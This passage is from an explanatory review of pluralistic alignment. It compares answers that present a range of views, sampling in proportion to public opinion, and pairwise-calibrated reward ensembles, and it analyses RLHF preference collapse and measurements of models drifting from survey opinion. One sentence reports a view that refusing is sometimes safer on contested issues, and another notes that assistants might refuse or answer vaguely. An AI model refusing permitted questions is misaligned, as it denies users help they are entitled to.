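| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Each side's approval of the balanced answer was only 0.06 lower than its approval of an answer that argued its own case, and the balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. This is good evidence that people who disagree can accept the same answer. However, the balanced answer was only a small improvement over the best default answer, which was Claude's. Conservatives preferred the balanced answer by 0.04, and liberals were about equally happy with either. Approval also fell much more on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval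 fell by 26% when the answer included the other side. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin". The study also provides little evidence about the argument from deliberation, since it measured how people rated an answer and not whether they reasoned better after reading it.

Another worry is that equal treatment favours whichever side already has more power. Stray and colleagues reply that the rule helps small groups. In the invented country, the 40% who support compulsory voting have as much say over the answer as the 60% who oppose it, so each supporter counts as much as one and a half opponents. They add that people often disagree about which side has more power, and that an assistant that openly favoured one side would lose the other's trust. The point about size only partly answers the worry, because a small group can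 also be rich and influential, and the rule would give it the same advantage.

The study assumed two sides per issue. For issues with more, Stray and colleagues suggest grouping people by opinion so that an answer with room for k positions represents any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With five positions, that means any group of 20% or more, but someone still has to choose k.

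### How developers make a model cover the range

The easiest way to get a range of views is to add an instruction such as "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives." Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tried this on the models of the time in *Modular Pluralism*. The responses often followed a rigid "on one hand" and "on the other" template, and the instruction did not reliably increase the number of values they included.

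Their alternative divides the work among several models. They trained six small "community" models, each on either news or social media from the American left, centre or right. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment. The system passes the question and all six comments to a larger main model, which combines the comments into one response. Because the main model only has to read and summarise, developers can use this method with a commercial model whose internals they cannot change. If they find that the system underrepresents a community, they can train another small model and add it.

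Feng and colleagues evaluated the responses on situations for which an existing dataset lists the relevant values. They used a separate model to measure what share of those values each response reflected. Compared with the strongest alternative, the system raised this share by 27.8% with Llama 2 13B as the main model and by 50.3% with ChatGPT. But the share was still low, at about 29% with ChatGPT. It rose to 38% when they added community models for the cultures of different continents, so the choice of communities made a considerable difference.

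The summary is also a weak point. Only about half of the community models' comments left any trace in the final response, so a view can have its own model and still not reach the user. A third of the response's sentences contained material that none of the models had supplied. Modular Pluralism's advantage over a plain instruction also did not extend to every subject. *VITAL* (2025) found that prompting consistently covered the range of views better on health questions.

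In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) instead trained a single model to give range answers without being instructed to. They started from about 31,000 social situations, each with a list of perspectives that a language model had written and people had checked. More than half of the lists contained at least one perspective that repeated another. Fu and colleagues removed the repeats, discarded lists that were then too short, and added perspectives to others so that each had at least five distinct ones.

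Training then had two stages. In the first, the model imitated 16,000 example responses, each a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. In the second, it wrote several responses to each question, and a program scored each one. The algorithm then made responses that scored above the average for their question more likely and the others less likely.

The reward has three parts. Coverage earns up to 1.5 points, depending on how many of the reference perspectives the response includes. Distinctness earns up to 0.3, depending on what share of the listed perspectives differ from one another. Correct formatting earns up to 0.2.

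To measure coverage, the program first masks common words from the question, because two sentences can look alike merely by sharing a phrase such as "compulsory voting." It then compares every perspective in the response with every reference perspective and scores how similar they are in meaning. A pair counts only if each is the other's closest match and their similarity is at least 0.70. The program then removes both from the comparison, so three rewordings of one argument can match at most one reference.

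Suppose the five reference perspectives on compulsory voting are liberty, turnout, civic duty, uninformed votes and the cost of enforcement. A response lists five perspectives, but three of them make the same point about liberty in different words, and the other two cover turnout and duty. It earns 1.2 points for covering three of the five references. It earns nothing for distinctness, because three distinct entries out of five is too low a share. If the response left out the two repeats, it would keep the 1.2 points and gain the full 0.3 for distinctness. Near-duplicate lines also incur a penalty of 0.2, which can cancel the formatting reward.

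When Fu and colleagues removed the distinctness reward, responses kept getting longer during training, but coverage barely changed. With the reward, response length stabilized, even though the only explicit limit was a very high cap. But giving distinctness as much weight as coverage lowered the coverage score on questions with five references from 54.6 to 43.7.

A range answer should leave out unreasonable views, but the reward does not directly discourage them if they are distinct. An extra perspective that matches no reference does not change coverage and still counts as distinct.

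On 2,000 test questions, the trained version of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, scored 47.2 for coverage, compared with 27.3 when Fu and colleagues only instructed the model to give a range of views. GPT-5.4, also instructed to give a range of views, and a rebuilt version of Modular Pluralism both scored 39.2. The test questions come from the same machine-written collection as the training data, so part of the gain may come from learning which perspectives that collection tends to list. On a benchmark built from people's own written opinions, the instructed GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained Qwen3-8B, though training still improved the smaller model considerably.

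Training a model for maximum equal approval would require different data. In *Politically Neutral AI* (2025), a research proposal, Stray suggests writing many answers with different degrees of slant to each of about 20 controversial questions, then surveying people on each side about every answer. Developers would use the results to train a model towards the answers with the highest equal approval, then test it on questions outside the training set. This training could also keep the model from adding too many views. As Stray and colleagues point out, a coverage score can only improve as a response includes more perspectives, whereas people may approve less of an answer that is tedious or gives space to their opponents.

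### Length, advice and short answers

Answers that present a range of views take time to read. Sorensen and colleagues accept that this design requires long responses, and ten perspectives on compulsory voting would be too many for someone who asked in passing. Defenders can reply that most questions don't need ten. The balanced answers in the 2026 study had two short paragraphs, and one participant liked that an answer on taxing the wealthy was "short and to the point". Even so, participants praised balanced answers less often than default ones for being clear and concise. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups when judging whether an answer is fair. A limit like that keeps answers readable, but developers then have to decide which positions to drop, a choice the design was meant to spare them.

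Listing views can also be a way of avoiding the question, as it would be in the case of the woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home. The Fairness Doctrine of 1949 required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting viewpoints. According to the essay *AI's Political Architecture*, many people believe it led broadcasters to avoid such issues instead. An assistant under a similar duty might answer vaguely or refuse to answer.

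Maximum equal approval guards somewhat against refusals, which may show no slant but are unlikely to win much approval from anyone. Vagueness calls for better writing, and a useful range answer would tell the woman what each choice depends on. If her father is falling at night and nobody can be there, the care home is probably better, but if he understands the risk and prefers to take it, she could arrange more help at home. This connects the views to her circumstances and leaves the decision with her. If she then says she has thought about all this and wants a recommendation, repeating the range would be unhelpful. Stray offers his rule as a default for when nothing more specific is known, so someone who accepts it could still let the assistant recommend something at that point.

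Other tasks leave no room for a range. A program that labels comments as hateful or acceptable must give each comment one label, and an assistant that fills in a yes-or-no form can tick only one box. Software can sometimes pass the decision to a person, but when it cannot, developers need a different design. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that other kinds of pluralism may suit short answers better.

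### Stating the support for each view

Readers may take two paragraphs of equal length to mean that two positions are equally well supported, which creates false balance if the evidence clearly favours one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the answer could also state the support or certainty for each view, although they warned in 2024 that models struggled to do this.

A view can have support from the public or from evidence, and a good answer would distinguish the two. On compulsory voting, an assistant could report that about 60% of the public are opposed, explain how strong the evidence is that compulsion raises turnout, and add that no evidence can settle how much the freedom to abstain is worth. If it gave only the poll result, readers might mistake a popular position for a well-founded one.

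The *CogGym* results suggest that models may be better at reporting popularity than at reproducing it. It is less clear how readers would react to figures on support, since the balanced answers in the 2026 study did not have to include them. People who learn that few others share their view might approve of the answer less. Stating the support for each view could therefore make an answer more informative but also make approval less equal.

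A range answer that reports a 60 to 40 split shows every user both positions and how common each one is, while a population-matching assistant shows each user only one position. Both designs depend on accurate figures for some chosen population, but they differ most in how they treat unpopular views. If 5% of the public wanted to abolish elections and choose representatives by lot, a range answer could mention this view in a sentence and give the figure. A matching assistant would give it to about five users in a hundred as the whole answer, without telling them that few people agree.

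Errors are also easier to catch when an assistant presents the range of views, because a reader can check a stated figure against a poll. If the assistant instead varies its answers to match the distribution of opinion, a single user can't check whether the frequencies are right. Matching also cannot show that a minority position has the better evidence, because the frequency of an answer reflects only how popular a view is.

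Modular Pluralism can produce either a range answer or one that matches a population. For a range answer, the main model summarises the six comments together. To match a population, it reads each comment separately and assigns a probability to every possible answer. The system then averages these probabilities, weighting them by, for example, the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents. If those shares change, a matching assistant gives some users the opposite answer, while only the figures change in a range answer that states the support for each view.

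## The case for matching the distribution of human opinion

Researchers who want an AI system to match a population's opinions may mean any of three designs, and an argument for one may give little support to the others. The usual design is sampling, in which each response takes one side and the assistant takes each side in proportion to the share of people who hold it.

An assistant can also state what share of people hold each view, telling every user that about 60% oppose compulsory voting. This requires a good estimate of how opinion divides, but the assistant doesn't have to vary its answers at random. *Demographic Pluralism* produces such estimates without retraining the model, by averaging several predicted distributions into one for the whole population. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the true split is never known exactly, so an assistant that matches a survey perfectly also copies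 the survey's errors.

Alternatively, developers can train several models with different preferences and have the system pick one for each user, with probabilities that make the mixture match the population. For a user who asks a single question, this looks the same as sampling each answer separately, but the two methods can differ over several questions. Suppose half the public supports both compulsory voting and a lower voting age, and the other half opposes both. An assistant that samples each answer separately matches the public on each question, but it tells half its users yes on one proposal and no on the other, a combination that nobody holds. Two models, one for each camp, would avoid this as long as each user stays with the same model.

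### What the proportions protect

One argument for all three designs is that minority views stay represented in proportion to their support. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily training can remove them. In its example, slightly more than half of the raters prefer one response and the rest prefer another. The idealised version of standard preference alignment then always gives the more popular response. So does Nash learning, a newer method that looks for answers no alternative can beat in head-to-head comparisons. If a few raters change their minds and the majority shifts, every user gets the other response, whereas a matching assistant's probabilities barely change.

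Opinion is also often divided. In 56.8% of the question-and-country pairs that *Demographic Pluralism* took from international surveys, no option had more than 60% support. But this argument doesn't favour answering at random, since an assistant that states the shares shows every user the minority view.

The argument from influence is better suited to sampling and to mixtures of models. Suppose each user has a one-in-ten chance of adopting the assistant's answer and otherwise keeps their own view. If everyone asks once about compulsory voting, an assistant that always opposes it raises opposition from 60% to 64%, and after ten such rounds to 86%. An assistant that samples its answers at the public's rates leaves opposition at about 60%, because the people it wins over to each side balance out.

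Sampling can change more minds than always giving the same answer. In the first round, the assistant that always says no converts 4% of the public, all in the same direction, while the sampling assistant converts 4.8%, half in each direction. Sampling therefore protects the overall balance of opinion, but each user still gets a one-sided reply. Sampling also requires current figures. If opposition has fallen to 50% but the assistant still uses the old 60%, a round of questions pushes opposition back up to 51%.

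Separate draws also preserve the independence that the jury theorem requires. Suppose the voters who copied a newspaper in the earlier example had each copied a separate draw from an equally reliable assistant instead. Their errors would be independent, and the majority would again almost always be right. Stating the shares does not preserve this independence, because everyone reads the same text and any slant in it pushes them all the same way.

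Researchers have a more practical reason to want a model that matches the distribution of opinion. Sorensen and colleagues list uses such as trying out survey questions on a model before paying people to answer them, and simulating societies of many interacting individuals. A pollster who only wants an estimate of the split could ask the model to state it, but a simulated society needs individual answers. For that, a mixture of models that each hold coherent views is more promising than one model that samples a new opinion for every question. These uses are a good reason to build such research tools, but the public doesn't have to use the same model.

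### Pairwise calibration

Preference alignment normally trains a single reward model to score responses, using people's choices between pairs of responses. Many datasets record only the majority's choice in each pair, so a narrow majority looks the same as unanimity. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning several reward models that disagree as often as people do. Developers who want a mixture of models can then use each reward model to train a separate assistant.

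Let p*(x, y₁, y₂) be the share of people who prefer response y₁ to response y₂ for a prompt x. An ensemble consists of k reward functions r₁ to rₖ, with weights α₁ to αₖ that sum to 1. The share of the ensemble that prefers y₁ is

p̂(x, y₁, y₂) = Σ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(x, y₁) > rⱼ(x, y₂)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε

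where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses from the model before this training.

Suppose 60% of people prefer a response that argues against compulsory voting to one that argues for it. A single reward function must rank one response higher for everyone, so its squared error in estimating that share is at least (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. Two equally weighted functions with opposite rankings reduce the error to 0.01, and weighting them 0.6 and 0.4 to match the split reduces it to zero.

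The method doesn't require data on who the raters are or which groups they belong to. But infinitely many mixtures of people could produce the same pairwise shares, so the learned functions may not correspond to any real group. One function might combine support for compulsory voting with opposition to a lower voting age, even if nobody holds both views. The method therefore can't guarantee the coherence that makes a mixture of models attractive for simulating people.

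Halpern and colleagues show that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method, even for one prompt and exactly known shares. But an approximate ensemble can be small. To prove this, they imagine choosing k people at random and giving each person's preferences equal weight. For any pair of responses, the share of these people who prefer y₁ has a variance of p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average squared error over all such random choices is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one choice must do that well. This means 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, are enough to keep the average squared error within ε, however large the population. With 25 functions, for instance, ε is 0.01 and the typical error is ten percentage points.

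A second guarantee limits the weight of extreme reward functions. Halpern and colleagues give each function a disagreement score, the probability that it and a randomly chosen person differ on a random comparison. A function is an outlier if its score exceeds β times the lowest achievable score plus a margin of (β + 1)√ε. They prove that, for any β of at least 2, outliers carry at most 1/(β − 1) of an ε-calibrated ensemble's weight. Developers can remove them without collecting new data, leaving an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))². If ε is 0.0001 and β is 11, outliers carry at most 10% of the weight, and removing them leaves a typical error of at most 11 percentage points.

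This gives little protection where people are deeply divided. If they split 60 to 40 on every comparison, the most typical function disagrees with 40% of people and the least typical with 60%. The threshold is then above 80%, so no function can count as an outlier. Since the score is an average over all prompts, a function can be ordinary on most subjects and appalling on one without crossing the threshold.

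The third guarantee is that results on a dataset carry over to new comparisons if the dataset is large enough. Datasets contain only a few raters per comparison. With four raters and a true split of 60 to 40, chance alone adds 0.6 × 0.4 / 4, or 0.06, to the expected squared error. This addition is the same for every ensemble, so developers can still look for the one with the lowest measured error. Apart from it, the measured and true errors of every ensemble of size k differ, with probability at least 1 − δ, by no more than

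√(2d′ log(eN/d′) / N) + √(log(1/δ) / (2N)), with d′ = 20(d + 1)k log(2(d + 1)k)

Here N is the number of comparisons and d measures how flexible the reward functions are. Even for simple functions with d = 1,000 and an ensemble of eight, d′ is about 1.55 million, and the bound is useful only if N is much larger than that. The largest dataset in the paper has 263,256 comparisons, so the experiments are better evidence that the method works on new prompts than the theorem is.

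In the experiments, Halpern and colleagues built ensembles of eight reward models from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, for each of four datasets. The first reward model learned to predict the observed shares, and each later one learned to predict the remaining error. They recalculated the weights after adding each model. On prompts not used in training, ensembles of two to four reward models were better calibrated than the best possible single reward function, which always sides with the majority. The gains levelled off at around six models. The reward models also ranked the same responses differently.

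However, this benchmark is easy to beat when opinion is closely divided. Two reward functions that always disagree and have equal weights predict a 50–50 split for every comparison. If the majority's share is p, their squared error is lower than the benchmark's by 0.75 − p, so they beat it without having learned anything whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average was 63% in the MultiPref dataset and 74% in HelpSteer2. The ensemble's success on Reddit summaries, where the average was 84%, is more convincing.

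Halpern and colleagues used the reward models to choose among existing responses and did not train an assistant from each one, so it is uncertain whether such assistants would match opinion as well as the reward models did.

Pairwise shares also don't determine how often people rank each option first. Suppose half the public ranks compulsory voting first, automatic registration second and no change last, while the other half has the reverse order. Every pairwise comparison is tied, and nobody ranks registration first. If the public were instead divided equally among all six orders, every comparison would still be tied, but a third would rank registration first. Kim and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity to show that no method can match first choices exactly from pairwise data alone. Their method calculates which divisions of first choices fit the comparisons and guarantees each option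 at least some fraction of its proportional share.

Halpern and colleagues, who proposed pairwise calibration, consider sampling especially valuable in creative work, but they think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues. An ensemble can also supply several responses for the user to see together. Shapira, Xiong and Singh suggest this in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, for cases where preferences are legitimately contested. On compulsory voting, the method might therefore be more useful for writing one answer that covers the range of views than for giving different answers to different users.

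### Answers by lottery

Lottery voting is a political counterpart to sampling. Everyone votes as usual, but one ballot drawn at random decides the result. In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, Amar (1984) proposed it for legislative elections. If 60% of a district votes for one candidate and 40% for another, their chances of winning are 60% and 40%. Across a hundred such districts, majority rule could give one party every seat, whereas lottery voting would give the other party about forty.

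Amar defends lotteries for choosing representatives but considers them unworkable for settling issues directly. He compares a legislature to a jury. American officials once handpicked jurors for their moderation and good standing, but many courts now draw them by lot to get a cross-section of the community. A compromise answer is somewhat like the handpicked jury. A sampling assistant is like the random one, except that its users never meet, so each hears from one side, whereas jurors hear one another's arguments before they decide. A range answer is closer to a mixed jury in this respect because it presents several sides to each user.

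Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, extends the case for lottery voting to group decisions. Under majority rule, a permanent minority may know before every vote that it will lose. When a decision can't be divided in proportion to support, a lottery can still give each side a proportionate chance of getting its way. Saunders thinks lotteries suit conflicts of interest in which no option is terrible, but not disputes about facts. He accepts that majority rule is probably better where majorities shift from issue to issue, because it satisfies more people. With a 60 to 40 split, a lottery gives an average of 52% of voters their preferred result (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% under majority rule.

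An assistant can usually include two positions in one response, so most of Saunders's reason for a lottery doesn't apply, except in tasks that require a single answer, such as labelling a comment. Members of a minority also have a claim to a chance of winning a group decision because it binds them, but an assistant's answer binds nobody.

People who agree to a lottery vote have also consented to let chance decide. The two sisters who ask the same assistant about their father's care don't know that it picks its answers at random, and one may act on advice that the other was told to reject. The assistant could warn them that it picked its answer at random and that 40% of people would say the opposite, but that warning would bring the reply close to an answer that gives the range of views. Assigning each user to one model would stop the assistant from contradicting itself when the same person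 asks again, but it would also give that person the same slant on every question.

Drawing one ballot at random to decide the outcome discourages people from lying about their preferences. Under majority-based rules with three or more options, a voter can sometimes gain by lying. In a lottery, a voter does best to name their true favourite, because their ballot has an effect only if it is drawn. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result for AI training, assuming that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. Under that assumption, one model can also have the same average effect on everybody's welfare as a system that picks a person at random and follows their wishes, so developers wouldn't always need a mixture of models. Discouraging lies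 is useful if organised groups try to influence training, but it matters more to developers than to the person asking for advice.

Someone can accept lotteries without accepting proportional ones. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) quotes the economist Richard Zeckhauser's warning that refusing to consider lotteries can lead to inequitable outcomes, but also notes that drawing a single ballot leaves the result to chance in almost every election. Maximal lotteries, the rule that Nash learning follows, use chance less often. They always choose an option that beats every other by a majority, so everyone in the invented country would be told "no". In the earlier three-way cycle between compulsory voting, registration and no change, they would give each option a one-in-three chance. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats alignment as a choice among such rules, so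 proportional matching is one candidate and needs its own defence.

### Popular views and harmful ones

A view's popularity is not a reason to believe it, and a user who asks for advice presumably wants reasons. Defenders can reply that an assistant that matches the distribution makes no claim about who is right and only avoids changing the balance of opinion. Saunders adds that a lottery, unlike majority rule, gives a minority a better chance of winning as its arguments persuade more people. If debate moves opinion from 90–10 to 60–40, the minority's chance in a lottery rises from 10% to 40%, but it still loses a majority vote.

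A matching assistant would respond in the same way, but only after somebody else had persuaded people. If 80% of a country opposed letting women vote, the assistant would argue against it in four out of five replies, however weak the arguments were. This is a serious drawback of leaving the balance of opinion alone, since that balance may be unjust.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that a matching model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. They suggest deciding which views are reasonable first and matching only within that window. If W(x) is the window for question x and P(y) is the share of people who hold view y, the assistant gives each view in the window with probability

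P′(y) = P(y) / Σ P(z), where the sum runs over every z in W(x)

Suppose a more detailed survey finds that 57% oppose compulsory voting, 38% support it and 5% want to take the vote away from a religious minority. Excluding the last view and dividing the other two percentages by 0.95 restores the split of 60 to 40.

Saunders makes a similar reply to the worry that an extremist might win a lottery vote. He argues that unjust policies are wrong however many people support them, so courts can remove them before the draw, just as they can strike down a majority's decision. He also considers requiring at least 10% support before an option has any chance of winning. A threshold is easier to apply, but it would exclude the merely unusual view, held by 5%, that representatives should be chosen by lot, and it would admit a hateful view with 30% support.

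Developers who want to keep out popular but harmful views must therefore judge which views are harmful. That weakens one attraction of matching, which is that the public, rather than the company, seems to determine the answers. The company, or whoever it consults, would decide which views may be expressed and use opinion data only to set how often each one appears. Excluding harmful views also does not answer the lottery objection, because each sister would still get one of two reasonable answers by chance.

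## Whether alignment training removes views or gathers them into one response

Alignment training makes a model's replies to the same question more alike. Whether this hides views from users depends on what the replies converge on. Users no longer see the case for compulsory voting if nearly every reply comes to oppose it. But if nearly every reply comes to set out both sides, each user sees more than a single base-model reply would have shown.

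### How training changes the odds

During pretraining, the penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned it. Suppose 60% of the web's replies on compulsory voting begin with "No" and the rest with "Yes". If a model assigns "No" a probability of q and "Yes" the rest, its average penalty is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is about 0.67. At q = 0.99 it is 1.85, because the model assigns almost no probability to a reply that appears 40% of the time.

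Preference alignment has a different objective. It starts from a model that developers have usually already instruction-tuned, and from a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the share of people who prefer response y₁ to response y₂ is

e^r(y₁) / (e^r(y₁) + e^r(y₂))

where r(y) is the reward for response y. If 60% of raters prefer the no to the yes, the gap between the two rewards must be ln(0.6/0.4), which is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

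The algorithm then looks for the probabilities π that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π_ref is the starting model. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model moves away from where it started, and β sets how much that matters. Developers include this penalty because a model trained on reward alone tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The best possible solution is

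π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, substitute r(y) = β ln(Z π*(y)/π_ref(y)) into the objective. It becomes β ln Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*, and that divergence is zero only when π equals π*.

Strictly, the formula describes complete texts, but it also holds for stances if all texts that take the same stance receive the same reward, as the following example assumes. The starting model says no 60% of the time, so the odds of a no are 1.5 to 1. At β = 1, training multiplies these odds by 1.5, and the share of noes rises to 69%. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the original odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the share rises to 98.9%, so users hardly ever see a yes even though 40% of the raters still prefer it.

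Adding a third response changes the outcome. Suppose the starting model sets out both sides 5% of the time, answers no 57% of the time, and answers yes 38% of the time. Raters split between yes and no as before, but 75% prefer the balanced reply to the "no" reply.

| Response | Starting model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 57% | 58.6% | 0.02% |
| Yes | 38% | 26.0% | under 0.01% |
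| Both sides | 5% | 15.4% | 99.98% |

With a small β, the objective that had almost eliminated the minority's answer now gives nearly everyone a range answer.

The outcome depends heavily on what raters prefer. If only 60% of them preferred the balanced reply to the "no", a model at the optimum for β = 0.1 would still give the balanced reply 83% of the time. If 60% preferred the "no" instead, it would give the balanced reply about 0.2% of the time and the "no" 98.7%. Sorensen and colleagues expect answers that give the range of views to emerge only to the degree that people prefer them, and they cite evidence that people are biased towards assertive responses. Developers often stop training before a model reaches the optimum, so the example shows the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

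### Preference collapse

The optimum also depends on the starting model, whose habits can outweigh the raters' opinions. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of preference alignment, distorts preferences even if the reward model represents them perfectly. Earlier work had mostly blamed the reward model, either because a single model cannot express everyone's preferences or because developers had fitted it to too little data.

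At β = 1, the trained model's odds are the starting model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. The trained model matches the raters only if the starting model gave the two answers equal probability. Suppose the starting model's answer is no 99% of the time. If raters are evenly divided, training leaves the split at 99 to 1. If 90% of raters prefer yes, the trained model's answer is still yes only 8% of the time. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, an answer with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero whatever the raters think. They show that this bias remains if developers replace the Kullback–Leibler penalty with others from the same broad family.

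The 98.9% in the earlier example has a different cause. The starting model there was fairly balanced, and the small β exaggerated the raters' majority. With no penalty at all, as Xiao and colleagues also note, the model always gives the majority's preferred answer, even if that majority is only 51%. Developers cannot fix the problem just by tuning β, because a large value preserves the starting model's lean and a small one turns a modest majority into nearly unanimous replies.

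Xiao and colleagues tested whether starting models are lopsided by drawing two responses to each prompt from two small models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, and comparing the probabilities the model gave them. One response was usually far more probable than the other, whereas the reward models' preferences were much more even. This is weak evidence about opinions, because the probability of a text shrinks with every token, so a long reply can be vastly less probable than a short one that takes the same side. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains much of the imbalance. A model could therefore divide evenly between yes and no and still produce these lopsided comparisons.

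Their remedy is to find a term R(π) that developers can add to the reward so that the optimum matches the raters' preferences. A matching model would have π(y) proportional to e^r(y), so r must equal ln π plus a constant. At the maximum, r + R + πR′ must also be the same for every response. Together these conditions give R + πR′ = −ln π + c. The left side is the derivative of πR, and integrating it gives

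R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

The two constants do not affect which model is best, so only the −ln π term matters. Its average is the entropy of the model's responses. The new objective therefore rewards variety directly instead of closeness to the starting model. In the two-answer example, it yields 60% no and 40% yes whatever the starting model.

This did not work on real text at first, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish and an objective that rewards variety among all of them rewards gibberish too. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, which is low for fluent text, was about 2,344 after this training, compared with about 7 after standard training. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy term only to responses that were reasonably probable under the starting model, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. This version reduced the divergence between the trained model's preferences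 and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The Llama model's responses also became more than twice as long.

However, a method can match people's preferences between responses without matching their opinions. In the example with three responses, the remedy would give the balanced reply 64% of the time, the no 21% and the yes 14%. These shares reflect what raters like to read, while the public still divides 60 to 40 on compulsory voting itself. The formula also doubles the weight of yes if there are twice as many equally good ways to argue for it, even though nobody has changed their mind. Xiao and colleagues tested the method on a general dataset about helpful and harmless responses, so its performance on political questions is uncertain.

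### Evidence that models move away from public opinion

Sorensen and colleagues supported their suspicion about alignment training with early measurements on multiple-choice questions. They took 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, such as whether divorce is morally acceptable. For each question, they recorded the probability a model gave to each option letter. A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so they put a few worked examples in the prompt. To stop the examples from favouring any letter, they used five sets with randomly chosen answers and averaged the results.

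They then compared each model's distribution with the answers of the American public, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. As a check, they shuffled the labels on each model's distribution, which kept it as spread out or concentrated as before but removed any connection to what the options mean.

| Model | Distance before alignment | Distance after | Shuffled, before | Shuffled, after |
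|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| LLaMA, tuned as Tulu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA, tuned as Alpaca | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Every model was further from American opinion after alignment training, and the same was true for Japan and Germany. The increases were large for most models. But the base models were not especially close to begin with, since even Gemma's distance of 0.36 was greater than the 0.26 between the American and Japanese publics.

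The one exception was GPT-3 on a second test, a 120-item personality questionnaire. Its distance from human answers fell from 0.60 to 0.44, while all the other models moved further away. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about all the GPT-3 results. They compared two later models, davinci-002 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, because OpenAI no longer offered the originals. They could not confirm that davinci-002 was a true base model or how OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo.

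Gemma's real and shuffled distances both rose by 0.16 after alignment training, so its real answers were 0.09 closer to American opinion than the shuffled ones both before and after. By this rough measure, training did not make Gemma worse at telling popular options from unpopular ones. It made the model concentrate much more heavily on one option, which increases its distance from public opinion whenever the public is divided or prefers another. The entropy figures fit this reading. The average was 0.99 for Americans, 1.40 for Gemma's base model and 0.81 for the aligned version, so the base model spread its answers more widely than the public and the aligned model less widely. Sorensen and colleagues concluded more cautiously that spread accounts for some of the base models' closeness to people and that the question needs further work.

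The table also suggests that preference alignment is not the only cause. Tulu and Alpaca are both versions of the first LLaMA model, instruction-tuned without a preference stage, yet Tulu ended up as far from American opinion as Gemma. Training on example responses can therefore produce the same effect. This may be because the examples mostly share one style and outlook, but the experiment doesn't show why.

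The main weakness of these measurements as evidence of lost views is their multiple-choice format. A model that has to choose a letter cannot set out the case for several options. If training had taught it to answer every open question with a fair account of both sides, its choice of letter would not show this.

### Evidence that the views move into one response

Lake and colleagues could observe this kind of change because they let the models write freely. They drew five responses to each of 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics from both the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, and had GPT-4 code each response as yes, no, both or other. The codes showed the shift from one-sided to two-sided answers described earlier. The average overlap in vocabulary between two responses to the same question also rose, from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, whose responses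 were about eleven times as long.

In a second experiment, Lake and colleagues checked whether the aligned model had dropped anything useful. They used 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is. GPT-4 rated how much of each base-model response also appeared in the chat model's response and, separately, how helpful the base-model response was. When the chat model left out much of a base-model response, that response was usually poor. They conclude that the apparent loss of diversity comes largely from removing irrelevant or low-quality material and combining the rest into longer responses.

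They also found that a base model can produce much the same responses without further training. In one test, the prompt contained example answers from the chat model and a summary of its answer to the question being asked. On the controversial questions, the closest of five base-model responses had a vocabulary overlap of 0.31 with the chat model's response, compared with 0.36 between two of the chat model's own responses. Because the summary supplied much of the content, this doesn't show that a base model would arrive at the same content unaided. Still, the result fits the formula for the optimum, in which training multiplies the probabilities of responses that the starting model could already give. The base model could already give the two-sided answer, and alignment training made it much more common.

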